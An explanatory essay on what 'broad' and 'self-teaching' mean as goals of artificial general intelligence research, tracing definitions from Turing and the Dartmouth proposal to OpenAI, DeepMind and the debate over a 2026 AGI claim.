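# Breadth and self-teaching as the goal of artificial general intelligence research

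## What "broad" and "self-teaching" mean as goals for a machine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with mental abilities as broad as a person's. The term also refers to the research that tries to build one. *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, an explainer from the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives a typical description of this research as an attempt to build software with "human-like intelligence and the ability to self-teach". AWS adds that the software should be able to perform tasks it wasn't specifically trained or designed for.

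That description joins two goals. Human-like intelligence is largely a matter of breadth, meaning how many different things the system can do. Self-teaching concerns where its abilities come from. A program that masters the board game Go by playing against itself is self-taught but can only play Go. A chatbot that handles law, cookery and physics is broad, but if it begins every conversation with no memory of the last one, it keeps nothing it learns. The hope for competence at untrained tasks draws on both goals, because a system can succeed at such a task either by applying what it already knows or by learning the task on the spot. It is hard to tell which happened from the finished work alone.

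### Breadth is not the same as skill

Narrow AI performs well only on the task or family of tasks its makers built it for, though it can be extremely good at them. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer, Bergmann and Downie (2024) give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist. They contrast such systems with a machine on the level of an "average, unremarkable human being", which would not need to be the best at anything.

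A pocket calculator is a simpler example of the same point. Asked for 317 times 913, it shows 289,421 at once. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) lists this multiplication among the very basic abilities to check in an advanced machine, though few people could do it in their heads. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but it can't read a letter from the tax office, guess what prompted it and phone to complain, as an average adult can.

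*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading progress toward AGI, turns this contrast into two scales. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance. The two scales are not fully independent, because lowering the required level makes the same system count as broader.

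The choice of people to compare with matters just as much. Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" must do most non-physical tasks at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. The average adult, the usual model of breadth, would probably fail this test, because hardly anyone is at once as good as the median bookkeeper, the median translator and the median programmer. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead require the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, and they expressly reject the pooled expertise of all such adults as the standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise uses AGI for roughly the level of a median human, and notes that the first such machine will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are. "As wide as a person" can therefore describe two very different machines, one with the breadth of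 a single person and one with the breadth of people taken together.

Breadth can be treated as two categories or as a scale. Morris and colleagues sort systems into narrow and general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these levels depend on the number and diversity of the tasks a system masters. A scale suits the many systems that do far more than one job but far less than everything. Researchers also disagree about which tasks to count. Both Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily skills such as walking or handling tools, while *Artificial general intelligence*, a topic page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, lists the need for a body among the open disputes.

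### Logic, creativity, empathy and recall

In everyday speech, human-like intelligence includes at least logic, creativity, empathy and recall. Researchers who want to test a machine need more exact terms, and some of these words turn out to be hard to define precisely.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind catalog of mental abilities, covers logic as reasoning, which it divides into several forms. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if every bill over $10,000 needs a second signature and this bill is for $12,000, then it needs one. Induction draws a general rule from particular cases, though the rule may be false. Abduction looks for the best explanation for an observation. If the accounts are off by exactly the amount of one bill, somebody probably entered it twice. Analogy applies a conclusion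 about one situation to a similar one.

Burnell and colleagues add that automatic pattern matching does not usually count as reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with their decision to judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how, since both pattern matching and reasoning can produce a correct answer. Hendrycks and colleagues address the problem by choosing questions carefully. They describe on-the-spot reasoning as the ability to solve novel problems that habit and previously learned routines cannot solve alone.

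Creativity means producing ideas that are both new and good, so neither a random string of words nor a correctly copied standard recipe is creative. Burnell and colleagues mention this definition but leave creativity out of their ten faculties because they consider quality subjective and different from field to field. They would instead test ingredients of creativity, such as the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues include ideational fluency, the ability to produce many ideas on a theme quickly. This is easier to score, but it measures quantity, so a system could do well by listing many dull ideas.

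Empathy has three parts: reading another person's state, feeling with them, and responding well. Researchers split the first into social perception (interpreting a face or a tone of voice) and theory of mind (working out what someone believes, wants or feels), and the third falls under social skills. A machine could read people and respond well without feeling with them, and most definitions of AGI require no more than that. Morris and colleagues, for example, state that AGI does not require consciousness or the capacity to have feelings. Reading people well also doesn't make a person or a machine kind. A swindler needs theory of mind as much as a nurse does, and Burnell and colleagues list persuasion and deception among the social skills.

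Hendrycks and colleagues divide recall into storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it, and retrieval, the ability to access stored knowledge fluently and accurately, without making things up. A system can be excellent at one and very poor at the other, for example if it retrieves old knowledge well but can't store anything new. Burnell and colleagues instead distinguish learning (acquiring knowledge) from memory (keeping it over time), though they concede that the two are hard to separate in a test. Recall, the last of the four everyday words, therefore leads into self-teaching, the second half of the goal.

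### Weights, training and context

Most current systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Developers run the network on enormous amounts of text, and later on tasks with graded answers, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make better outputs more likely. The developers then usually freeze the weights and put the model into use. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes language models as normally trained once and then left unchanged.

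The context is the information available to the model while it works, such as the user's request, the conversation so far, documents and messages from other software. The harness is the software around the model that controls what goes into the context and what the model can do. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) count standing instructions, accumulated notes, libraries of skills and control code as parts of the harness.

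*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) writes a model's behavior as $\pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid c)$, the probabilities of its possible outputs given weights θ and context c. If the network's design is fixed, experience can therefore change later behavior only through c or θ. New material in the context takes effect immediately without changing the weights, but old and new experience must share limited space, and the model must process the material again each time it is used. A lesson stored in the weights takes up no context space, but putting it there takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can worsen performance on others.

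### Monday, Friday and the next version

"Self-teaching" can mean in-context learning, continual learning or self-improvement. Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant the job of entering suppliers' bills in an accounting system that did not appear in its training. Refunds must be entered as negative bills, and the system rejects them unless they include a department code.

On Monday the assistant reads the help pages, tries to enter a refund and gets an error message. It adds a department code, the entry goes through, and it handles the next twenty refunds correctly. This is in-context learning. The assistant's weights have not changed, but its outputs depend on its context, which now includes the error message and the successful entry. If the firm closes the session and the harness saves nothing, the assistant will make the same mistake on Tuesday.

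Whether the assistant still knows about department codes on Friday depends on continual learning, which means gaining knowledge or skill from ongoing experience and keeping it without losing earlier knowledge. Chen and colleagues explain that training the model a little every night is unattractive because retraining a large model after every session costs far too much, and training on a handful of recent cases tends to weaken its general abilities. A cheaper method is to leave the weights frozen and have the assistant keep notes. *Learning on the Job (2026)* describes an agent that does this, using an external memory to store lessons from verdicts on its work and from later corrections.

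An assistant that keeps notes can still lose earlier knowledge. If the firm's other office records refunds as positive entries, a note that reads "always enter refunds as negative bills" will cause errors in work the assistant used to get right.

In the older technical sense, a file of notes did not count as learning. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace how research on continual learning traditionally assumed a separate training stage, changes to the weights, and data supplied from outside, and they argue for a wider meaning that includes memory and skill files. A skeptic can reply that looking something up is different from knowing it. Burnell and colleagues, who also favor judging the whole system, admit that doing so resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. For the firm on Friday, the difference has no practical effect.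 It would start to matter once the notes outgrew the context, or if the job depended on a skill that nobody can put into words.

Self-improvement is an AI system's contribution to making itself or its successors, such as the next version of the assistant, more capable. If engineers collect the week's records and train the new model on them, the old assistant has contributed something, but people designed the training. The assistant contributes more if it writes practice problems about refunds, checks the answers and selects the training examples, and more still if it writes the training software. Because self-improvement is a matter of degree, a claim that a system "improves itself" means little until one knows which parts people did. The new version may also be worse at something else, since each round of revision risks eroding what earlier rounds established, as Hou and colleagues point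 out.

The line between using a model and training it is an engineering convention that can change. Fan and colleagues gave a model access to its own weights and had it write new values into them, without a training algorithm. If an assistant could do this reliably, it might store what it learns in its weights within days, and continual learning would then be hard to distinguish from self-improvement. The two are easy to distinguish in present systems, where a model may help write the code for its successor but still forget every conversation it has.

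### What a system can do, or what it can learn

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by whether they require an AI that can *do* tasks out of the box or one that can *learn* to do them. OpenAI's definition is based on performance and refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The learning-based definitions that Morris and colleagues review include Murray Shanahan's, of an AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, goes further and treats skill as only the output of intelligence. He defines intelligence itself as skill-acquisition efficiency, roughly how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. *On the universal definition of intelligence*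 (2026) quotes an older phrase for the same idea, "the capacity to acquire capacity".

The two approaches can rank the same machines in opposite orders. Suppose two assistants start work at a firm on Monday. The first was trained on thousands of examples from the firm's accounting system. The second has never seen the system but learns it well enough to make no mistakes after Wednesday. On Monday the first is plainly better, but if the firm later changes to different software, the second may be the only one worth having. Neither ranking is wrong, and a firm that never changes its software has no reason to pay for fast learning.

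According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), performance-based definitions risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while definitions based on skill acquisition risk being so tight that they measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Goldfeder and colleagues favor learning-based definitions partly because speed of adaptation to new tasks is an obvious measure, whereas a performance test needs an ever-growing list of things to check. That advantage seems overstated, because somebody still has to choose the new tasks, and a system may adapt quickly to accounting software but slowly to people. Chollet's own definition is relative to a "scope of tasks".

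Many definitions combine breadth and self-teaching. Morris and colleagues' scheme is about performance, but it includes learning new skills among the tasks a general system should be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing new information as one of ten equally weighted abilities. Researchers still disagree about whether learning is one ability on the list or the source of the others, and the answer depends on whether anyone can write the list in advance. If the tasks that matter are known and stable, developers could in principle train a system on all of them, and self-teaching would be useful but not necessary. If new tasks keep arriving, a system that doesn't learn can stay broad only as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones.

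## How researchers and companies have written down the goal, 1950 to 2026

### Turing's child machine and the Dartmouth summer

Researchers wrote about machines with wide abilities, and about machines that learn, before artificial intelligence had a name. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, which most people now call the Turing test. In it, a judge questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. At the end of the paper, Turing considered how anyone could write a program good enough to play the game. He thought it would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wanted a faster way to write it, because he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and sixty people working at that pace would need some fifty years, even "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

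Turing suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so simple enough to program. The experimenter would build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

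Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, making the machine more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward and less likely to repeat whatever came before a punishment. Turing saw that this could not be the whole method, because each signal carries little information. A child who could learn a poem only by guessing its words, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed" by the end. The teacher would also need a language for giving the machine facts and orders. Turing had used rewards and punishments to teach one simple machine a few things, but he did not consider the experiment a real success.

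In this plan, learning is a way to save labor. Turing ultimately hoped for breadth, machines that would "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". If sixty programmers had written the adult mind by hand, it could have played the imitation game just as well. The child machine isn't fully self-taught, since a human teacher chooses most of its lessons. Turing accurately foresaw one feature of modern systems, that the teacher would be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil. He also explained that a machine with fixed rules can still change, because the rules that learning alters are less basic than those that govern learning. Similarly, a neural network's weights change during training while the training algorithm stays the same.

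Five years later, four American researchers proposed a two-month, ten-person study of what they called artificial intelligence, to be held at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) starts from the conjecture that people can describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

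Self-improvement, the fifth of their seven topics, takes up three sentences. They thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some existing schemes for this deserved study, and that researchers could probably also treat the question abstractly. They did not say what the machine would improve, or how anyone would recognize success. On creativity, the seventh topic, they conjectured that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking in having some randomness, guided by intuition, an idea they called incomplete. None of the seven topics concerns understanding other people.

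The Dartmouth group therefore wrote down both breadth and self-teaching, but did not ask for both in one machine. Their research program covered several problems, and they expected a significant advance in "one or more of these problems". Like Turing, they thought the main obstacle was programming, not hardware, but they differed from him on method. Turing hoped that teaching a machine would spare people from having to describe an adult mind in full, whereas the Dartmouth group conjectured that such descriptions were possible.

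### The turn to narrow programs, and calls to turn back

The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth four, later wrote in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were the first to start programming computers for general intelligence, in 1954. Their General Problem Solver treated every problem as turning one expression into another by permitted steps. Rearranging an equation fits that pattern well, but deciding how to break bad news to a friend does not, because nobody can list the permitted steps. McCarthy thought Newell and Simon had been over-optimistic because they had too simple an idea of what human-level intelligence requires.

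The field then moved away from general programs. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson, another of the field's early leaders, described a major shift toward "performance programs", whose competence was highly specialized. Chess was the most famous case. Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort, as recounted in *What is AGI?* (2013) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Newell and colleagues also gave a caution that has held up better than the prediction. They wrote that there might be a trick to chess that relates to human thought as the wheel does to the leg, working very well without helping us understand how people think.

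IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not apply its skill to any other kind of problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) made the same complaint about Watson, the IBM system that defeated two *Jeopardy!* quiz show champions in 2011. They wrote that moving Watson's technology to insurance or call centers would require new programming and people to score a lot of data. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task.

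McCarthy believed researchers had settled for narrow systems because progress was slow and there was demand to exploit what they had already discovered. He thought these pressures had led many of his colleagues to redefine AI "mistakenly", in ways that left the hard part of the work to people. In his lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he added that taking such redefinitions seriously held back progress, especially by students. His own view had not changed. In *What's Left to Do in Artificial Intelligence* (1988), he described the aim as making computer programs "as intelligent as people" and credited it to Turing.

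McCarthy thought the hard part was deciding what is relevant. In what he called a bounded informatic situation, a person decides in advance which facts and phenomena to consider, and the program reasons within those limits. An astronomer sets such limits when he calculates a comet's orbit from Newton's laws and ignores the gas escaping from the comet. People usually have to act without them. McCarthy's example is an exam question about how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. A student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. To grade these replies, the examiner needs knowledge about gravity, shadows and janitors that nobody could have listed in advance.

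This demand for breadth is unusually strict because it rules out any finite list of subjects. McCarthy asked for less learning. He wanted "elaboration tolerance", the ability of a program to take in a new fact about a problem without starting over. For instance, it should cope if someone mentions halfway through that a stopwatch is available. This is closer to accepting advice than to acquiring a skill. McCarthy favored systems built on logic and expected people to write down much of the knowledge.

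In a 2005 article that Adams and colleagues quote at length, Nilsson argued that real human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted researchers to pursue this by building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each task. Like Turing, he proposed starting with limited built-in abilities, which had to include the ability to improve through learning.

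The same article contains Nilsson's "employment test". In its first form, an AI program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the share of those jobs it can do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* treats the well-known coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and works out how to make coffee, as a special case of the employment test. MIRI reports that Nilsson then softened his criterion to require only that people could automate the jobs, not that anyone had done so, partly because many of the jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind later also chose to grade a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

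Nilsson recommended building educable systems, but his employment test doesn't require one. A firm could pass it with thousands of separate programs, each built for one job. MIRI discusses a smaller version of this case, which it calls "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs in one system. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, though MIRI concedes that this is also true of many people. It would lack the ability to solve fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary settings, and to apply what it learns in one field to another.

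MIRI nevertheless preferred Nilsson's test to the alternatives, and suggested making it precise with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each. No single person could pass all those exams, but MIRI argued that a machine with general intelligence, near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train itself for them much faster than a person could. On this view, a machine would probably pass by learning, though the exams would still not test its ability to learn.

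Adams and colleagues closed the gap by making learning a requirement. Their paper grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, where researchers tried to agree on a road map. They described the goal as systems with "the broad range of general intelligence found in humans", and treated Nilsson's version as a pragmatic statement of it. They then adapted a list of requirements from John Laird and Robert Wray. New tasks must not require reprogramming, and the system must learn in diverse ways, bit by bit, while it operates. Laird and Wray had asked for a fixed structure for all tasks, but Adams and colleagues allowed the structure to change dramatically over time, provided the system, not its programmer, made the changes. They also ordered their milestones to follow a child's mental development, much as Turing might have done. All of this was provisional, and they expected nearly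 every group of researchers to want a slightly different list.

### Where the name came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about the danger of war. Gubrud wrote mainly about molecular manufacturing, in which tiny self-copying machines would build products from the molecule up. He feared that countries with this technology could produce weapons so fast that each would feel pressure to strike first. He argued that advanced AI could create much the same danger by removing people from factories and armies, because people get tired, make mistakes and "resist being herded into senseless wars".

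Gubrud's definition covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples included running a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle. The definition is mostly about breadth and mentions learning only in the word "acquire". Gubrud did not require the machines to be conscious or to resemble a brain. When Burnell and colleagues quoted the definition in 2026, they left out the words "industrial or military", which makes it look more like a definition of a mind and less like one of a replacement workforce.

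He also noticed a consequence of machine learning that Turing had not discussed. Once one machine has the knowledge, people can copy it without putting each copy through a "20-year educational process." It hardly mattered for his purposes whether a system learned its skills or was built with them, because an army of copies would be equally dangerous either way. He described self-improvement as something human-level systems might go on to do, possibly with explosive results, but did not include it in the definition.

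The phrase did not catch on until other people came up with it independently. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says they worried that this title was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001. A few years later, someone told Goertzel that Gubrud had used the phrase earlier.

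Goertzel wasn't especially fond of the name "artificial general intelligence". He liked that it recalled the *g* factor, the general factor that psychologists extract from mental test results, but he thought "general" was misleading because every real system will be better at some kinds of problems than at others. The main alternative was "strong AI", but that implied existing systems were weak, which was a poor description of Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used the term for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

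Burnell and colleagues quote the 2007 book's description of AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, which can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to handle problems they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". This last clause is the clearest early requirement for self-teaching in a definition of AGI. It requires the finished machine to learn, whereas Turing treated learning as a way of building the machine. The requirement for breadth is rather weak, because "a variety" could mean ten kinds of problem or ten thousand, and the quoted words contain no comparison with people. WorldCat's catalog entry for the book adds "self-improving" to the list of qualities.

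In a talk from the same period, Goertzel (2007) again described AGI in terms of learning, as a system that can reflect on itself and "creatively learn and adapt". He found "distressingly little research" of this kind, which he attributed to the difficulty of the work.

In the 1990s, funding and interest were low, and anyone who talked about building real thinking machines risked ridicule. "People thought you were a nutcase," Goertzel told Musser (2026) for the *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Goertzel was recalling how others treated his own cause some thirty years earlier, and the written record is more mixed. Nilsson published his call for a return to general programs in 1995, in the magazine of the field's main American association, and McCarthy kept up his complaints throughout the decade. Goertzel himself remarked in 2007 that mainstream AI conferences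 had recently held several workshops on human-level intelligence. Perhaps eminent founders could say in print what would have harmed a younger researcher's career. Goertzel and Pennachin dropped "Real AI" as too controversial, which is better evidence of the mood than Goertzel's later recollection because they were responding to it at the time.

### From research goal to company mission

OpenAI, which made AGI the center of its mission, defined it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles Nilsson's employment test but sets a higher bar, since the systems must outperform people, not just match them. Unlike Nilsson's proposal for an educable machine, the definition leaves out learning. A system that learned nothing after its initial training would qualify if it did the work.

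Several details of the definition are hard to apply. "Systems" is plural, so it's unclear whether one system must do most of the work or whether a collection of specialized systems would be enough. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people spend on them or the money they bring in. Which work counts as valuable also changes over time. If machines make translation almost free, it will account for a smaller part of the economy's value, and the work that remains valuable will tend to be whatever machines still do badly. People also do many things that require intelligence but earn nothing, such as raising children or settling a quarrel between friends.

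OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also gives a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This version drops the economic test, conveys breadth only through the word "generally", and again leaves out learning. A company can hold both definitions without contradiction, but a machine that reasons better than almost anyone and is too slow or unreliable to replace an accountant could meet this one and fail the economic one.

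The definition had legal consequences for OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer. Microsoft's rights covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. The words "generally smarter" are a poor basis for such a contract, since each side would have a financial interest in reading them differently. METR's *AGI*, an overview of definitions by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites a December 2024 TechCrunch report that the two companies had a financial definition, and gives the threshold as $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies announced revised terms requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

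Accountants can check a profit threshold, but it is nearly useless as a measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from one narrow product, and a machine with every human ability would fail the test if its owner gave it away or if competitors drove the price down. The expert panel can consider breadth and learning, but it can only verify AGI against some definition. A panel that used the 2007 book could easily reach a different answer from one that used the charter.

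METR also lists 10% growth in the world economy as a definition, citing Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Such growth depends on regulation, investment and how quickly firms adopt new tools, as well as on what the machines can do. METR itself uses the term only for AI that does nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that take months. This definition is still tied to work but measures ability instead of income.

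Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI" in 2023. The group included Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier. They separated performance from generality and replaced the single threshold for AGI with five grades. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. At the time, they placed ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in the lowest grade of general AI, because they could attempt many tasks but did most of them less well than the median skilled person.

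Morris and colleagues leave economic value out of their grades and include learning new skills in the range of tasks. This keeps a weaker form of the 2007 book's clause about unfamiliar problems, because learning is now one ability among many. Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg, took the same approach in 2026 and made learning one of ten mental faculties.

| Who and when | Breadth | Learning | Economic output |
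|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | All purely intellectual fields, as a hope | Yes, as the way to build the machine | No |
| McCarthy and colleagues, 1955 | Many research problems, not all in one machine | Yes, including self-improvement | No |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Nearly all industrial and military operations that need intelligence | Acquiring general knowledge | Yes, alongside military use |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Thousands of paid jobs | Yes, in the system he recommends but not in his test | Yes |
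| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | A variety of problems and contexts | Yes, including problems unknown at creation | No |
| Adams and colleagues, 2012 | The range found in humans | Yes, during operation and without reprogramming | Yes, through Nilsson's goal |
| OpenAI, charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | No | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Yes, as one kind of task | No |
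| OpenAI and Microsoft, reported 2024 | No | No | $100 billion in profits |

Gubrud and Nilsson, neither of whom was writing for a company, both defined the goal partly by the work that machines could take over, while DeepMind, which emphasized learning, is part of one of the world's largest companies. The difference between learning and output is therefore not simply a difference between researchers and companies. OpenAI's charter leaves out learning, but that doesn't mean the company considers it unimportant. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". That is self-improvement, the fifth topic of the Dartmouth proposal, though OpenAI presents it as a way to get better systems and not as part of what makes a system an AGI.

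In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles that, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), dealt less with a future AGI and more with present concerns, including power. The text still mentions cooperation with "other AGI efforts". In *Our principles*, the company also says it is ready to update its positions as it learns more, and promises to be open about when and why it changes its operating principles. The reason for the change in emphasis is unclear. A company might talk less about AGI because it has come to doubt the concept, because it thinks the goal is close and practical problems are now more pressing, or because customers and governments ask about other things.

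### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He said people might look back on this period as when AGI was created, possibly with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived".

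The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, replied within days. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman could have used his own company's charter, which would have required evidence about performance in most of the economy's valuable work. The 2007 book's definition would have required evidence about learning unfamiliar problems, and the reported terms with Microsoft would have required financial accounts. Because neither man chose among these standards, nobody can say what would prove either of them wrong.

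The society then compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. These include the imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, and a list of ten very different tasks by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Some of Astra's results were impressive. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and it came close to a perfect score on a set of unfamiliar puzzles in one of two test set-ups. For other proposals, the evidence was missing or second-hand. For the imitation game, for example, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, a criticism that applies to the field as well as to Brockman and Huang.

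The society warned against crediting Astra with abilities that several systems had shown between them. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model stronger than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had then formalized and checked it. The warning matters for any definition based on breadth, because a company's whole range of models will look broader than any one of them. It matters less under the charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural.

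Researchers disagreed about Astra along the old division between breadth and learning. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI had arrived with language models, years before Astra. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of that time were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In his view, predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a machine that masters it can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. Like Morris and colleagues, he treats skill separately from generality, so an early chatbot could be general and still not very good.

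Joscha Bach, who helped write the 2012 road map, judges machines by how they learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. Present models, which train on most of the internet, do poorly by that standard however many tasks they can do. Goertzel, another contributor to the road map, had been using Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and did only what he could do himself, though faster. Objecting that a machine can do only what a person can is strange if the goal is to match a person, but it makes more sense given that Goertzel regards the human level as "an arbitrary point" and always expected machines to pass it.

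Musser concludes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others AI still lacks essential abilities. Commercial interest is another reason to ask which definition a speaker is using. Brockman's company sells Astra, and Huang's sells the chips that developers use to train and run such models. That doesn't make their statements false, and academics' reputations and grants also depend on how people describe the goal. Published statements can't show how much money or rivalry has influenced the wording. Finding out would require internal records or interviews with the people who chose the words.

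The long history of this goal does not show that it is a good one. Turing, Nilsson and Goertzel may all have wanted a broad machine that learns because humans were the only example of high intelligence they had to copy. Some researchers reject AGI as a goal altogether. Whether generality is possible, and whether it requires learning, are questions about intelligence that the history of the goal does not settle.

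## Theoretical arguments for and against generality and learning

### Why a fixed stock of skills runs out

The main theoretical argument for learning is that nobody can list in advance all the tasks a general machine will meet. As new kinds of task appear, a machine with a fixed set of skills can do a smaller share of what people need done, while one that learns well can become broader by picking up the missing skills. Under one definition in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), a general system should acquire "an extremely wide range of specific knowledge and skills" on its own and improve its abilities through "self-directed learning".

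Chollet develops the argument in most detail, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that developers can raise a system's skill at any known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. His example is a program that stores every situation it has seen with the right response, and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game without becoming better prepared for the next one. Chess misled people for a similar reason. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have some general ability to acquire skills, but a machine can play well without that ability. Chollet grants that task scores are the right measure when the specified task is all that anyone wants done.

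One gap in the argument is that developers could do the learning instead of the machine. If they notice new tasks and train a new version in time, users get a machine that can handle them as they arise, even though no version learns while in use. The argument is strongest where developers can't keep up because a task is too rare, too private or too urgent.

A system that learns quickly may not learn widely. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) argues from Chollet's definition of intelligence that a more intelligent system is also more general, since it can apply its intelligence to a broader range of potential skills. This conclusion needs a further assumption, because good learning extends breadth only within the range of things a system is able to learn. A system could learn any board game in an hour and never learn to calm an angry customer.

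### Good's feedback loop

The British statistician I. J. Good gave a different reason to care about what a machine can do for itself. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

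Learning has little role in this version but a larger one in an earlier version. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a human baby, and then, for a little more money, "the baby Newton and better". Like Turing's child machine, this last machine would get its adult abilities from teaching. People would also teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

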